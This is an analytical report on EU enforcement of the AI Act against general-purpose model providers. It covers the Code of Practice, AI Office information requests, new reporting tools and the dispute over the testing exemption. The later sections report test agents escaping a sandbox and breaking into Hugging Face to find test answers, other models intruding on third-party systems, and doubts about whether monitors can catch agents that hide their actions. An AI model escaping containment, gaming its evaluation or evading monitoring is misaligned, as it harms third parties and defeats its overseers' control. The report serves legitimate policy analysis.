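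The guidelines have a friendlier tone towards all providers than the table may suggest. According to the law firm BCLP, the Commission promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate" approach and expected providers to help by making compliance easier to check. The law firm Paul, Weiss adds that the Commission encouraged companies that wanted this treatment to approach the Office themselves. A non-signatory that contacted the Office early and sent a thorough explanation could therefore hope for much the same reception as a signatory.

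### Informal contact and confidential filings

In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission said it expected providers of new models to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff during the year, and it offered support, especially to signatories. Providers had little legal obligation to take part. Article 53(3) already required them to cooperate with the Commission, but only as necessary for it to exercise its powers and responsibilities under the Act. The Commission's powers to request information and access did not yet apply.

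The best published account of these contacts comes from Andreas Mätzler, a partner at Prighter, which acts as the EU representative of model providers. Mätzler writes that he saw supervision before August 2026 at first hand and that it was "very cooperative". He was well placed to judge, because a representative handles a provider's correspondence with the authorities. But he describes how the Office behaved, which is little evidence of how far his clients had got with testing or security. He also has some reason to stay on good terms with the Office, because Prighter is paid to help providers comply.

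The Office did not always get what it wanted through friendly contact, even with a signatory. Anthropic met the Commission several times about Claude Mythos Preview but did not give it access to the model.

Even companies that had not signed the Code had to submit notifications of systemic-risk models and reports of serious incidents. The Commission told providers to send these documents through EU SEND, a secure system for exchanging files with EU institutions, and to use the same system to ask the Commission to reassess a model's classification.

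Signatories had to send two more documents, a safety and security framework and a model report. In the framework, a company sets out how it identifies systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The model report shows how the company applied that framework to a particular model. For example, if a company promised in its framework to add safeguards once a model could find unknown software flaws, the Office should be able to check in the model report whether the new model could do so and which safeguards the company added.

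Non-signatories had to report how they intended to comply. These reports probably gave the Office much less useful information than model reports, because a company can describe its plans once and in general terms, while a model report has to cover the results for a specific model.

The Commission does not appear to have published how many notifications, incident reports or model reports it received during the year, or how many non-signatories sent a report. The public therefore cannot tell whether Meta or DeepSeek filed anything. Confidentiality rules protect the contents of these documents but are unlikely to prevent the Commission from publishing totals.

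### The signatory taskforce

The AI Office also set up a taskforce for signatories early in 2026, about half a year after the duties took effect (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). Most signatories joined, and the taskforce must meet at least once a year. The European Commission confirms that the AI Office chairs it, that its purpose is to help apply the Code coherently, and that its rules of procedure and list of members are public.

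The taskforce has met more often than required. It held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, and CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* summarises the discussion. One subject was how providers could use data on how people use a model to find risks that pre-release tests had missed. For instance, a provider might learn from this data that people were connecting its model to laboratory equipment, which its testers had never tried.

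The participants also discussed marginal-risk clauses, which let a company relax its own safety rules if a competitor has already released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. These clauses could weaken the Code considerably. OpenAI put one in its safety framework in April 2025. The reasoning is that if a rival's model already gives people usable instructions for a cyberattack, a second model that does the same adds little danger. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest, and several such models may do more harm than one.

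The AI Office told the companies they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital-Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) adds that the Office attached strict conditions on evidence and procedure, and describes the result as requirements for providers. That description is slightly too strong, because the taskforce cannot amend the Code or the Act. But the Office will judge whether signatories follow the Code, so a company that ignored its interpretation would take a risk.

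The Office published its report on the meeting on 3 August 2026. Signatories in the taskforce had learned the Office's position 17 days before everyone else and could argue against it. This is an advantage of signing, though the Office has reduced it by publishing the reports.

### What a signature was worth

When the first companies signed the Code, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were generally expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. UGGC Avocats went further and told clients that the Code should give signatories a presumption of compliance. PYMNTS reports that the Commission had explicitly denied this in its guidelines.

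Signing makes it easier to explain compliance, but it also creates work. A company that follows the Code has to write a framework, report on each systemic-risk model and, in many cases, let outsiders test it. A non-signatory can leave out a measure if it has a good substitute. The European Commission promised signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden", which is plausible for a large developer that already did most of what the Code requires. Such a company does not have to devise its own method and defend it to officials who can compare it with the Code.

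Signing gave providers almost no extra protection during the first year. The Commission promised to overlook signatories' incomplete measures, but it could not fine any provider for them until August 2026, whether or not the provider had signed. Signatories stood to benefit mainly from how the Office would treat them after that, when it could send binding requests and the Commission could count fulfilled commitments in their favour when setting a fine.

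The AI Office's small staff may make this investment more valuable. A team of about 40 people cannot examine every company closely and has good reason to start with those it knows least about. But the most dangerous models may well come from signatories, since most of the leading Western developers signed. If the Office focused on companies only because they had not signed, it would spend much of its time on less dangerous models.

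### Whether the difference is lawful

According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Meta's refusal is evidence that companies were not literally forced, because the Commission could not and did not punish it for refusing. But rejecting a legally voluntary code can still have disadvantages, and the Commission openly told companies that they could receive more requests if they did not sign.

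EU law requires authorities to treat comparable situations alike unless they have an objective reason not to, as the Court of Justice explained in *Arcelor Atlantique* (2008). The Commission has a fairly good reason to ask signatories fewer questions, because it already has their frameworks and model reports. The Act also distinguishes between signatories and non-signatories, for instance by giving the AI Office the task of monitoring whether signatories keep to the Code.

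This justification depends on how much the Office knows about a company. Suppose a non-signatory sends a 200-page gap analysis with all its test results, while a signatory sends a vague model report. If the Office then sent ten requests to the non-signatory and none to the signatory, it could not claim to be making up for missing information. Each request would also have to be necessary for assessing compliance, which a missing signature alone does not show.

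The promise of good faith is harder to defend. Two companies might both need until March 2026 to finish the same protection for their model weights, though only one had signed. The signature may be some evidence of good intentions, but it does not make the unprotected weights any safer in the meantime. If the Commission later counted those months against the non-signatory alone, that company could reasonably complain of unequal treatment.

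Signatories can hold the Commission to what it published. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the competition case mentioned earlier, the Court also held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines and cannot depart from them without good reason. The Commission therefore could not easily treat a signatory's slow start in autumn 2025 as a breach of the Code in 2027.

Another problem is that the gap analysis compares companies with the Code even if they rejected it. Paul, Weiss sums up the guidelines as "The Code is King". Meta objected that the Code goes beyond the Act. If Meta is right about a particular measure, it should not have to justify leaving that measure out. The Commission can avoid this problem by asking a company about a gap and then deciding the case under Article 55 rather than the Code. If it fined a company simply for departing from the Code, it would be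 treating a voluntary code as law, and the company would have a strong case in court.

### Whether companies complied

Outsiders can check compliance with only a small part of Article 55, so even full compliance would produce little public evidence. Companies often publish test results and safety frameworks, but incident reports go to the authorities in confidence, and a company that described its security in detail would help thieves.

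Published frameworks are also weak evidence that the Act changed anything. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Signatories would therefore probably have published most of theirs without Article 55. A company can also have a policy on catastrophic risks without signing the Code, as Meta did when it published its framework in February 2025, five months before it rejected the Code.

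xAI provides somewhat better evidence that the Code had an effect. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without publishing a safety report, which researchers at rival companies criticised. On 20 August, three weeks after announcing that it would sign the safety chapter, it published both a report on Grok 4 and a risk management framework to replace an earlier draft. The Act did not require this for Grok 4 before August 2027, because the model was already on the market. The signature may have prompted xAI to publish, but the criticism and its overdue promise from Seoul could also explain the timing.

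The documents did not prevent people from using Grok to make sexualised images of real people. In January 2026, the Commission opened a case against the social network X over these images under the Digital Services Act, which already gave it powers over X as a platform. The year without enforcement of the AI Act therefore mattered less for a company with a large platform than for one that only sells access to a model, against which the Commission had no comparable law.

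Just before the deadline, OpenAI publicly set out how its work on safety, security and transparency matched the Code, as Daws (2026) reported on 31 July 2026 in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. The timing suggests that the approach of enforcement gave the company a reason to do so. The account is limited as evidence of compliance because it contains only what OpenAI chose to say, and the public could not compare it with the model reports as the AI Office could.

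There is stronger evidence that the large signatories took part in the process than that they met the four duties. For non-signatories there is hardly any evidence either way, partly because of how the Commission organised the year. It gave signatories a taskforce whose reports were published, but received any explanations from other providers in private. A low number of known breaches would be weak evidence of compliance, since the Commission could not yet investigate.

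Some outside groups did not want the cooperative approach to last. Before August 2026, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and vice-president Henna Virkkunen, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve", Soares reports. They accepted that penalties should come only in appropriate circumstances, but argued that the whole system would not be credible without them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said they wrote before the Commission's first decisions so that the letter would not look like criticism after the fact.

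## August 2026: the powers take effect and the first requests go out

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. About three weeks later, the AI Office used the mildest of them, sending requests for information to more than 30 companies. Companies that ignored the Office's questions now risked a fine, though providers' duties had not changed in August.

The Office also took on new work on AI systems that day. Chatbots now have to tell people they are AI, companies have to label deepfakes, and authorities can enforce the Act's bans on practices such as harmful manipulation. When the European Commission announced these changes at the end of July, it published a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. That code is separate from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and does not concern Article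 55.

### Three ways to report a breach

The Office launched three reporting tools together with the new powers.

| Tool | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems that the Office supervises |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a provider | Breaches involving AI systems or models |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on a model | Breaches by the model's provider |

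The complaint tool is the only one open to everyone, and it does not cover models. For example, people can use it to report a chatbot that pretends to be human, but not a company's failure to test the model behind it. The European Commission said at the launch that effective enforcement also depends on member states appointing national authorities and giving them enough resources.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

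The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, widened the Office's responsibility for AI systems. The 2024 text already let the Office supervise a system if the same provider developed both the system and its model. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows that the new Article 75 makes this responsibility exclusive, so national authorities can't act against these systems on their own. It also adds systems whose model comes from another company in the same group, and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

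The Office now supervises Google's Gemini app, for example, because Google also developed the model. It does not supervise certain systems even when one company made both the system and the model, such as those in medical devices and other regulated products, and those for critical infrastructure or the courts. If a bank trained its own model and built a credit-scoring tool on it, the bank's financial supervisor would still oversee the tool.

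The Omnibus did not change the powers over models. Osborne Clarke's copy shows no changes to Articles 88 to 91, and Article 93 is also unchanged. But the Omnibus gave the Office several powers over the AI systems in its remit that the Commission does not have, or does not clearly have, over models.

| Power | AI systems supervised by the Office | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect company premises | Yes (Article 75a) | No |
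| Order a company to preserve documents and data | Yes (Article 75a) | No express power |
| Recover the cost of a case from a company that broke the rules | Yes (Article 75a) | No express power |
| Fine a company for breaking binding commitments | Yes (Article 75c) | No express power |
| Impose daily penalties | Yes, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover (Article 75c) | No clear power |
| Publish decisions, naming the company | Required (Article 75d) | Not required |

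The Office could charge OpenAI for every day it refused to hand over documents about ChatGPT after a formal decision ordering it to do so, but the Commission could only impose an ordinary fine if OpenAI withheld the safety tests of the model behind ChatGPT. Legislators may not have intended this difference. The amendment was meant to simplify how the Act works in practice, and reopening the rules on models would have restarted some of the arguments of 2023.

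Some of the Office's new work will come later because the Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Once those rules apply, providers of high-risk systems in the Office's remit will have to report serious incidents to it within 15 days, or within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. Article 55 still doesn't specify a number of days for reporting serious incidents involving models.

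From 2 December 2026, a new ban in the Act covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent. The Office has to enforce the ban against model providers' own image generators before the extra staff posts planned for 2027 become available.

### Pressure for and against early use

The researchers and civil-society groups who wrote to the Commission in July wanted it to start using its powers over models quickly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Because so few people worked on enforcement, she wanted them to focus on the few providers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. She suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because nothing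 had visibly gone wrong yet.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only weeks before the powers took effect. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with silence. The Commission could not yet have forced OpenAI to answer questions, but it could have said more in public.

The US government had been pressing the EU to regulate AI less strictly since early 2025. At the AI summit in Paris that February, Vice-President JD Vance urged the EU not to strangle technology companies with the AI Act. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen responded in an interview with Ta Nea, *Χένα Βιρκούνεν* (2025), that companies could put most AI products on the market freely, but that testing was necessary where the risks were high, as in hospitals or transport.

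Donald Trump also threatened to retaliate against EU fines on American technology companies. Realitatea's *Uniunea Europeana incepe investitia masiva in inteligenta artificiala* mentions the threat and reports that Virkkunen told the Financial Times the EU wanted to help and support companies when it applied its AI rules. By September 2025 she was more combative, calling the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act "our sovereign legislations" and promising to keep enforcing them, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen defends application of European digital legislation*. In July 2026, after the EU announced its €890 million fine for Google, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

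Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) suggested that the new powers could add to tension with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But most of the American threats concerned fines and the two platform laws, so it is hard to tell whether the threats affected how the Office used the AI Act. A request for information was at least a fairly safe way to begin, because it does not accuse anyone of a breach. The Commission could also send requests to companies on three continents at once, which made it harder to present the requests as an attack on American firms.

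In October, Virkkunen told European news agencies that some companies were under so much competitive pressure that they might release products without enough testing. She thought the industry's warnings about dangerous AI might be partly marketing, but said that a company that called its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

### When the requests went out

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the AI Office sent the first requests on Monday 24 August, while Mondaq gives the date as Saturday 29 August.

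Mondaq's date must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on Wednesday 26 August. The error probably comes from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post from the weekend of 29 August, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes. Mätzler's date fits Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, and Mätzler's firm may well have received some of the requests on behalf of its clients. So the Office most likely sent the requests on 24 August, and Virkkunen made them public two days later. On 1 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists in outline what the requests covered.

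### Who received them

The number of companies in each group is less certain than the total. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq apply that figure to the copyright questions alone. But in October Virkkunen said that about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Those add up to about 30, which suggests that the spokesman's figure covers both groups.

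Mätzler's account differs slightly. He writes that providers of systemic-risk models received *additional* questions about Article 55, so some companies may have had to answer both sets. Either way, only about ten companies had to explain how they met their Article 55 duties, which is close to the narrow focus Touzet had asked for.

The Commission did not initially name any recipients. The first confirmation appeared in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa dated 9 October. Virkkunen said the Commission had requested information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she did not identify. It is unclear whether the Chinese companies received the safety questions, the copyright questions or both.

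Google, Meta and Mistral probably received requests, but the Commission has not confirmed this. In August, Euractiv asked the three companies, OpenAI and Anthropic whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. If the spokesman's description was accurate, at least one European company must have received a request.

OpenAI and Anthropic received formal questions even though both had signed the Code of Practice. The Commission had warned that non-signatories might receive more requests, but outsiders cannot check whether they did without a full list of recipients and the questions sent to each.

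Virkkunen gave Euractiv another reason for treating companies differently, saying that some received no request because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. That cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission was in close contact with them too. In November, Virkkunen said that the safety questions had gone to all the main AI companies. The companies left out may therefore have been smaller ones, or the Commission may have sent more requests after August.

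### The questions about safety

Borak (2026) had expected this choice of subject, writing at the end of July in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office was likely to begin with issues such as safety and security.

According to Virkkunen's description in Euractiv, the Commission asked how companies protect their models and the physical infrastructure they run on, so that neither people nor an AI can steal the models. For example, an AI agent with access to a company's internal systems could copy a model's weights to an outside server. OpenAI's agents had just got out of a test environment, which made this scenario seem less far-fetched than it would have a few years earlier.

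The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside testers, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These questions cover security, testing and risk mitigation, three of the four duties in Article 55. None of the public descriptions mentions the fourth, reporting serious incidents, although on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents.

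The question about outside testers goes furthest beyond the wording of the Act. In November, Virkkunen said that companies with very capable models must have external experts test them, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Code of Practice calls for signatories to do this in many cases. Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it, and the preamble includes internal testing as an option.

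A non-signatory could therefore answer that its own staff had tested the model, but it would then have to show that this testing was good enough. The Commission can still ask about outside testing, because the answer helps it judge how far to trust a company's results.

The Commission enclosed guidance with the requests on how companies should have this external testing done, TVN24 reports. Virkkunen said advanced models had become harder to assess, so testers needed a high level of expertise and enough time. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that received it could find it harder to argue, in a later case about a fine, that it hadn't known what good testing involved.

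Mätzler likewise thinks the requests as a whole show that the Office expects providers to have used the year without sanctions to prepare. By August 2026, they should have checked whether their models count as general-purpose and carry systemic risk, written the necessary documentation and appointed an EU representative. They should also have signed the Code or found another way to do what its three chapters require.

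### The questions about training data

The other set of questions concerned the copyright policy and the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires. Euractiv had earlier found that many companies had published very little or nothing.

Accounts differ on which companies the Office selected. Mondaq describes them as companies that had published no detailed summary *and* had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Euractiv, relying on Virkkunen, reports that the Commission contacted developers that had not published a summary *or* had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen's version is probably right, since she was responsible for the requests. It also makes the group larger, because a company that had published a good summary could still have received a request for not answering the informal questions.

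A missing summary is much easier to discover than poor security, because anyone can check online whether one has been published. It does not always prove a breach, because the grace period for older models also covers the summary. Some companies may therefore have been able to reply simply that the grace period still applied to their models.

These requests have little to do with systemic risk, but they show what the new powers changed for companies that had avoided the Office. Until August 2026, a provider could ignore an informal question about copyright with almost no consequences. After that, the Office could repeat the question in a formal request and start a process that might end in a fine.

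### The answers

The Office titled the documents "Simple request for information", but the recipients probably had to answer. Virkkunen had said before August that such requests would "become mandatory", according to Pisonero Hernández.

The companies do not seem to have tested the point, at least on safety. On 9 November, eleven weeks after the requests went out, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had replied and the Commission was analysing their answers. She was talking about the safety questions, so her statement may not cover the 20 or so companies that the Commission had asked about copyright.

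A full set of replies is a good result for a first attempt, particularly if it includes Chinese companies that had not signed the Code. But Virkkunen did not say how complete the answers were. A company could reply on time and describe its commitment to security without saying how many employees can copy its model weights.

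## July to December 2026: the agent incidents and the dispute over models under test

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems. The Commission's powers over model providers took effect days later, so it had a serious case almost at once. But some of the models were unreleased, and the Act exempts most testing before release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act on everything that had happened.

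### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, in a test that began on 9 July, an agent found a previously unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages for the sandbox and used it to get online. The agent then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

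More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, which draws on technical details presented at the Black Hat security conference in August, describes a collective of model instances that shared ways of breaking in. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. The agents had compromised parts of its production infrastructure, the systems that run the live service, but other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected.

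Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had already reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations. It disclosed them on 30 July. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out. They got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, without needing any unknown flaws. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so Anthropic may have missed one of these intrusions for about three months.

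Researchers disagree about the cause of the incidents. Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the EU's scientific panel, also co-chairs a UN panel on AI, which warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. AI researcher Yann LeCun sees the incidents mainly as engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The AI Office does not have to settle this argument, because Article 55 requires a provider both to assess the risk that its model acts against instructions and to secure the infrastructure the model runs on.

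### How the Commission found out

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's case from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

Commission officials gave a different account. On 31 July they told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public, and that it would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally" (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

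Both accounts may be right. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, so officials could have read about the attack there and learned of OpenAI's part from OpenAI a few days later. Benifei may also have been thinking of Parliament and the public, who depended on what the companies chose to publish. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance similarly complained that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it.

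OpenAI also appears to have filed a formal report, since Euractiv reported that it had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. It filed no such report on the RubyGems attack. The Office knew about that attack and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv. But the Office may have started that contact itself, which makes it a poor substitute for a report.

### Whether OpenAI had to report

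Even if the Act covers a model under test, the provider has to report only serious incidents. The Act defines these by the harm they cause, such as serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law, and does not list hacking itself.

The Hugging Face attack could still qualify as a serious incident. Hindustan Times reports that the agents used stolen or compromised credentials. If the agents reached personal data, there might have been a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The cost of investigating and repairing the systems might count as serious harm to property. But it is hard to argue that the attack irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, because Hugging Face contained it and kept running.

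The Code of Practice is clearer. It sets deadlines for a signatory's initial report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. A successful attack on another company's production systems fits the five-day category fairly well. If OpenAI first suspected its own models when it read Hugging Face's disclosure, a report by 21 July would have been on time.

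This may be why OpenAI reported an incident that the law did not clearly require it to report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), written for the training company Future Prep, questions whether the report was required. A signatory also has little to gain from reading the definition narrowly, because the Office checks whether signatories follow the Code. If so, the missing RubyGems report is harder to explain, unless the attack did little damage.

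In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026), also a member of the scientific panel, reaches a firmer conclusion, considering the Hugging Face incident reportable but warning that future incidents may not be. Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, thinks even this incident probably falls outside the reporting duty because of the exemption for testing. Since the two disagree about the most prominent incident so far, a company would have little guidance when deciding within five days whether to report the next one.

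The duty also depends on the provider noticing the incident, so a stricter deadline would not help with attacks the provider misses. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems independently, and Anthropic found its three cases only when it reviewed old test runs. In November, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO reports that she also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

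Microsoft president Brad Smith called for mandatory incident reporting at an industry summit in Dublin in October, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. The EU already formally requires such reporting, but it is difficult to decide which incidents and models the requirement covers.

### The October reports of an investigation

The AI Office asked the main developers about security in August, and the incidents came up again at a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. According to the European Commission, the panel discussed cases in which companies had lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

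Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that Virkkunen opened the meeting and described the August requests. The security questions in those requests included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, she also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models. The agents in these cases had attacked companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States.

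The Commission's record of the meeting does not mention a qualified alert. An alert would have added little, because the Office already knew about the incidents and had begun asking questions.

On the same day, Virkkunen told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks of rogue AI. Four days later, around 400 scientists, including Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant incidents. They wanted new frontier models kept off external networks at first, and hoped the registry would eventually be public. Their letter does not directly contradict Virkkunen, since a law can give a regulator enough power without specifying how companies must build a sandbox. But the Act does not provide for the registry they wanted.

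On 14 October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin relayed the details in The Next Web, which had not verified them. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office had judged these insufficient and sent requests for information. Punto Informatico wrote that Virkkunen had confirmed an investigation in her speech in Dublin that day. However, Virkkunen did not name the companies, and in the passage that Constantin quotes, she mentioned only requests for information about security, external testing and the monitoring of models' use.

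The August requests covered the same subjects, so the "investigation" was probably the exchange that had begun in August, described in stronger terms. Hardwareluxx was more careful, noting that the Commission had so far only asked for information and had found no breach.

Under the implementing act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a company's rights of defence depend on formal proceedings. Journalists calling the questions an investigation would not by itself give either company those rights.

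### The November questions

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November, this time about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen described them to four Portuguese journalists three days later, and a Commission spokesperson gave more detail to the news outlet Rapporteur. Taken together, the accounts of Diário de Notícias and Uuk show that the Office wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
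- which of them had affected Europe, and how
- which models had caused them
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The answer to the question about models could decide whether the testing exemption applies, because the exemption covers only models that are not yet on the market. The question about effects in Europe fits the Commission's theory of when the Act covers an escaped model. The question about how practices have changed lets the Office examine the period after July, for which the Commission can certainly impose fines.

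The last question is more technical and concerns monitoring. Companies try to catch misbehaving agents partly by reading their reasoning traces, but Küsters argues that this offers little practical protection. Someone who reads one agent's record after an attack may see its plan clearly, but a company running millions of such records needs a system that raises the alarm in time. The UN panel expects more capable models to become better at hiding their activity. If the companies confirm this, the Office will have reason to doubt their assurances about monitoring after release, which was one of the Office's subjects in August.

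Asked what might follow, Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that it was "also possible" to open investigations. She noted that several American states were already investigating. The press had reported an EU investigation nearly four weeks earlier, but Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, still spoke of one as an option. The Commission could have opened proceedings without announcing them, but then her answer would have been misleading.

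In their November open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain also pointed to loss-of-control incidents in which AI systems had attacked European IT systems. They wanted the Commission to follow up its requests by using its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

On 1 December, after a meeting of the EU's telecoms ministers, Virkkunen promised that the Commission would make full use of its enforcement powers. Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports her remarks in Hungarian and mentions no new step against either company. Several ministers wanted an international agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays Politico's reporting. Hungary had also proposed placing outside evaluators in AI laboratories.

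### Which models were on the EU market

The exemption for testing ends when a company places the model on the market, so the dispute depends on whether each model was already on the market when the incident occurred.

| Model | Company | On the EU market at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Probably, though its launch and the attack were close together |
| Unnamed pre-release model | OpenAI | Apparently not |
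| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Uncertain, because the tests go back to April |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Uncertain, because its release was restricted |
| Internal model | Anthropic | Apparently not |

Hindustan Times names GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed pre-release model as the OpenAI models involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wrote before August that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, and that OpenAI therefore had duties for it under the Act. DW reports that GPT-5.6 launched earlier in July, after a delay requested by the US government. This leaves a small doubt about whether the launch came before the agents left the sandbox.

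The Commission's guidelines count versions from the same large training run as one model, so a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with weaker safeguards would count as the model on sale. It would therefore not help OpenAI much to argue that it was testing a different version from the one customers use.

The same rule might cover the unnamed model if OpenAI had built it from the training run used for a product already on the market. If it came from a new run, it was a separate, unreleased model. The rule could also benefit OpenAI if the training run were old enough for the August 2027 deadline to apply.

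Anadolu Agency identified the Anthropic models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one. Opus 4.7 is a commercial model, but it matters whether customers in Europe could already use it when it entered another organisation's systems. The Act does not require a model to be on general sale, only that the provider supplies it for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, so a contract with one European bank might be enough for Mythos 5.

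The internal model would be covered only if Anthropic was also using it in a way that the guidelines treat as placing it on the market, such as for work essential to a service it sells. A cybersecurity test would not normally count as such a use.

### The exemption for testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models from the Act until a company places them on the market or puts them into service, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 September that lawmakers and legal experts were unsure how the exemption applied to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed environment, and were debating whether to update the law.

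A Commission official, quoted by Punto Informatico, says the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase. But the official says the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official thinks happened with Hugging Face. Lawyers object that the Act covers only models already on the market.

The exception for real-world testing does not settle the matter for the Commission, even though OpenAI's test affected Hugging Face's real servers. Article 3 defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI *system*, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, in order to collect data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. A week-long trial of a delivery robot in a shopping street would fit this definition. OpenAI's test falls outside it because OpenAI meant its agents to stay in the sandbox and did not set out to learn anything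 by letting them attack Hugging Face.

The lawyers can also rely on the similar exclusion in the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. Under Recital 97 in the preamble, the duties on models should apply once a model is on the market. A model's escape does not place it on the market, because the Act describes that as supplying the model, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face.

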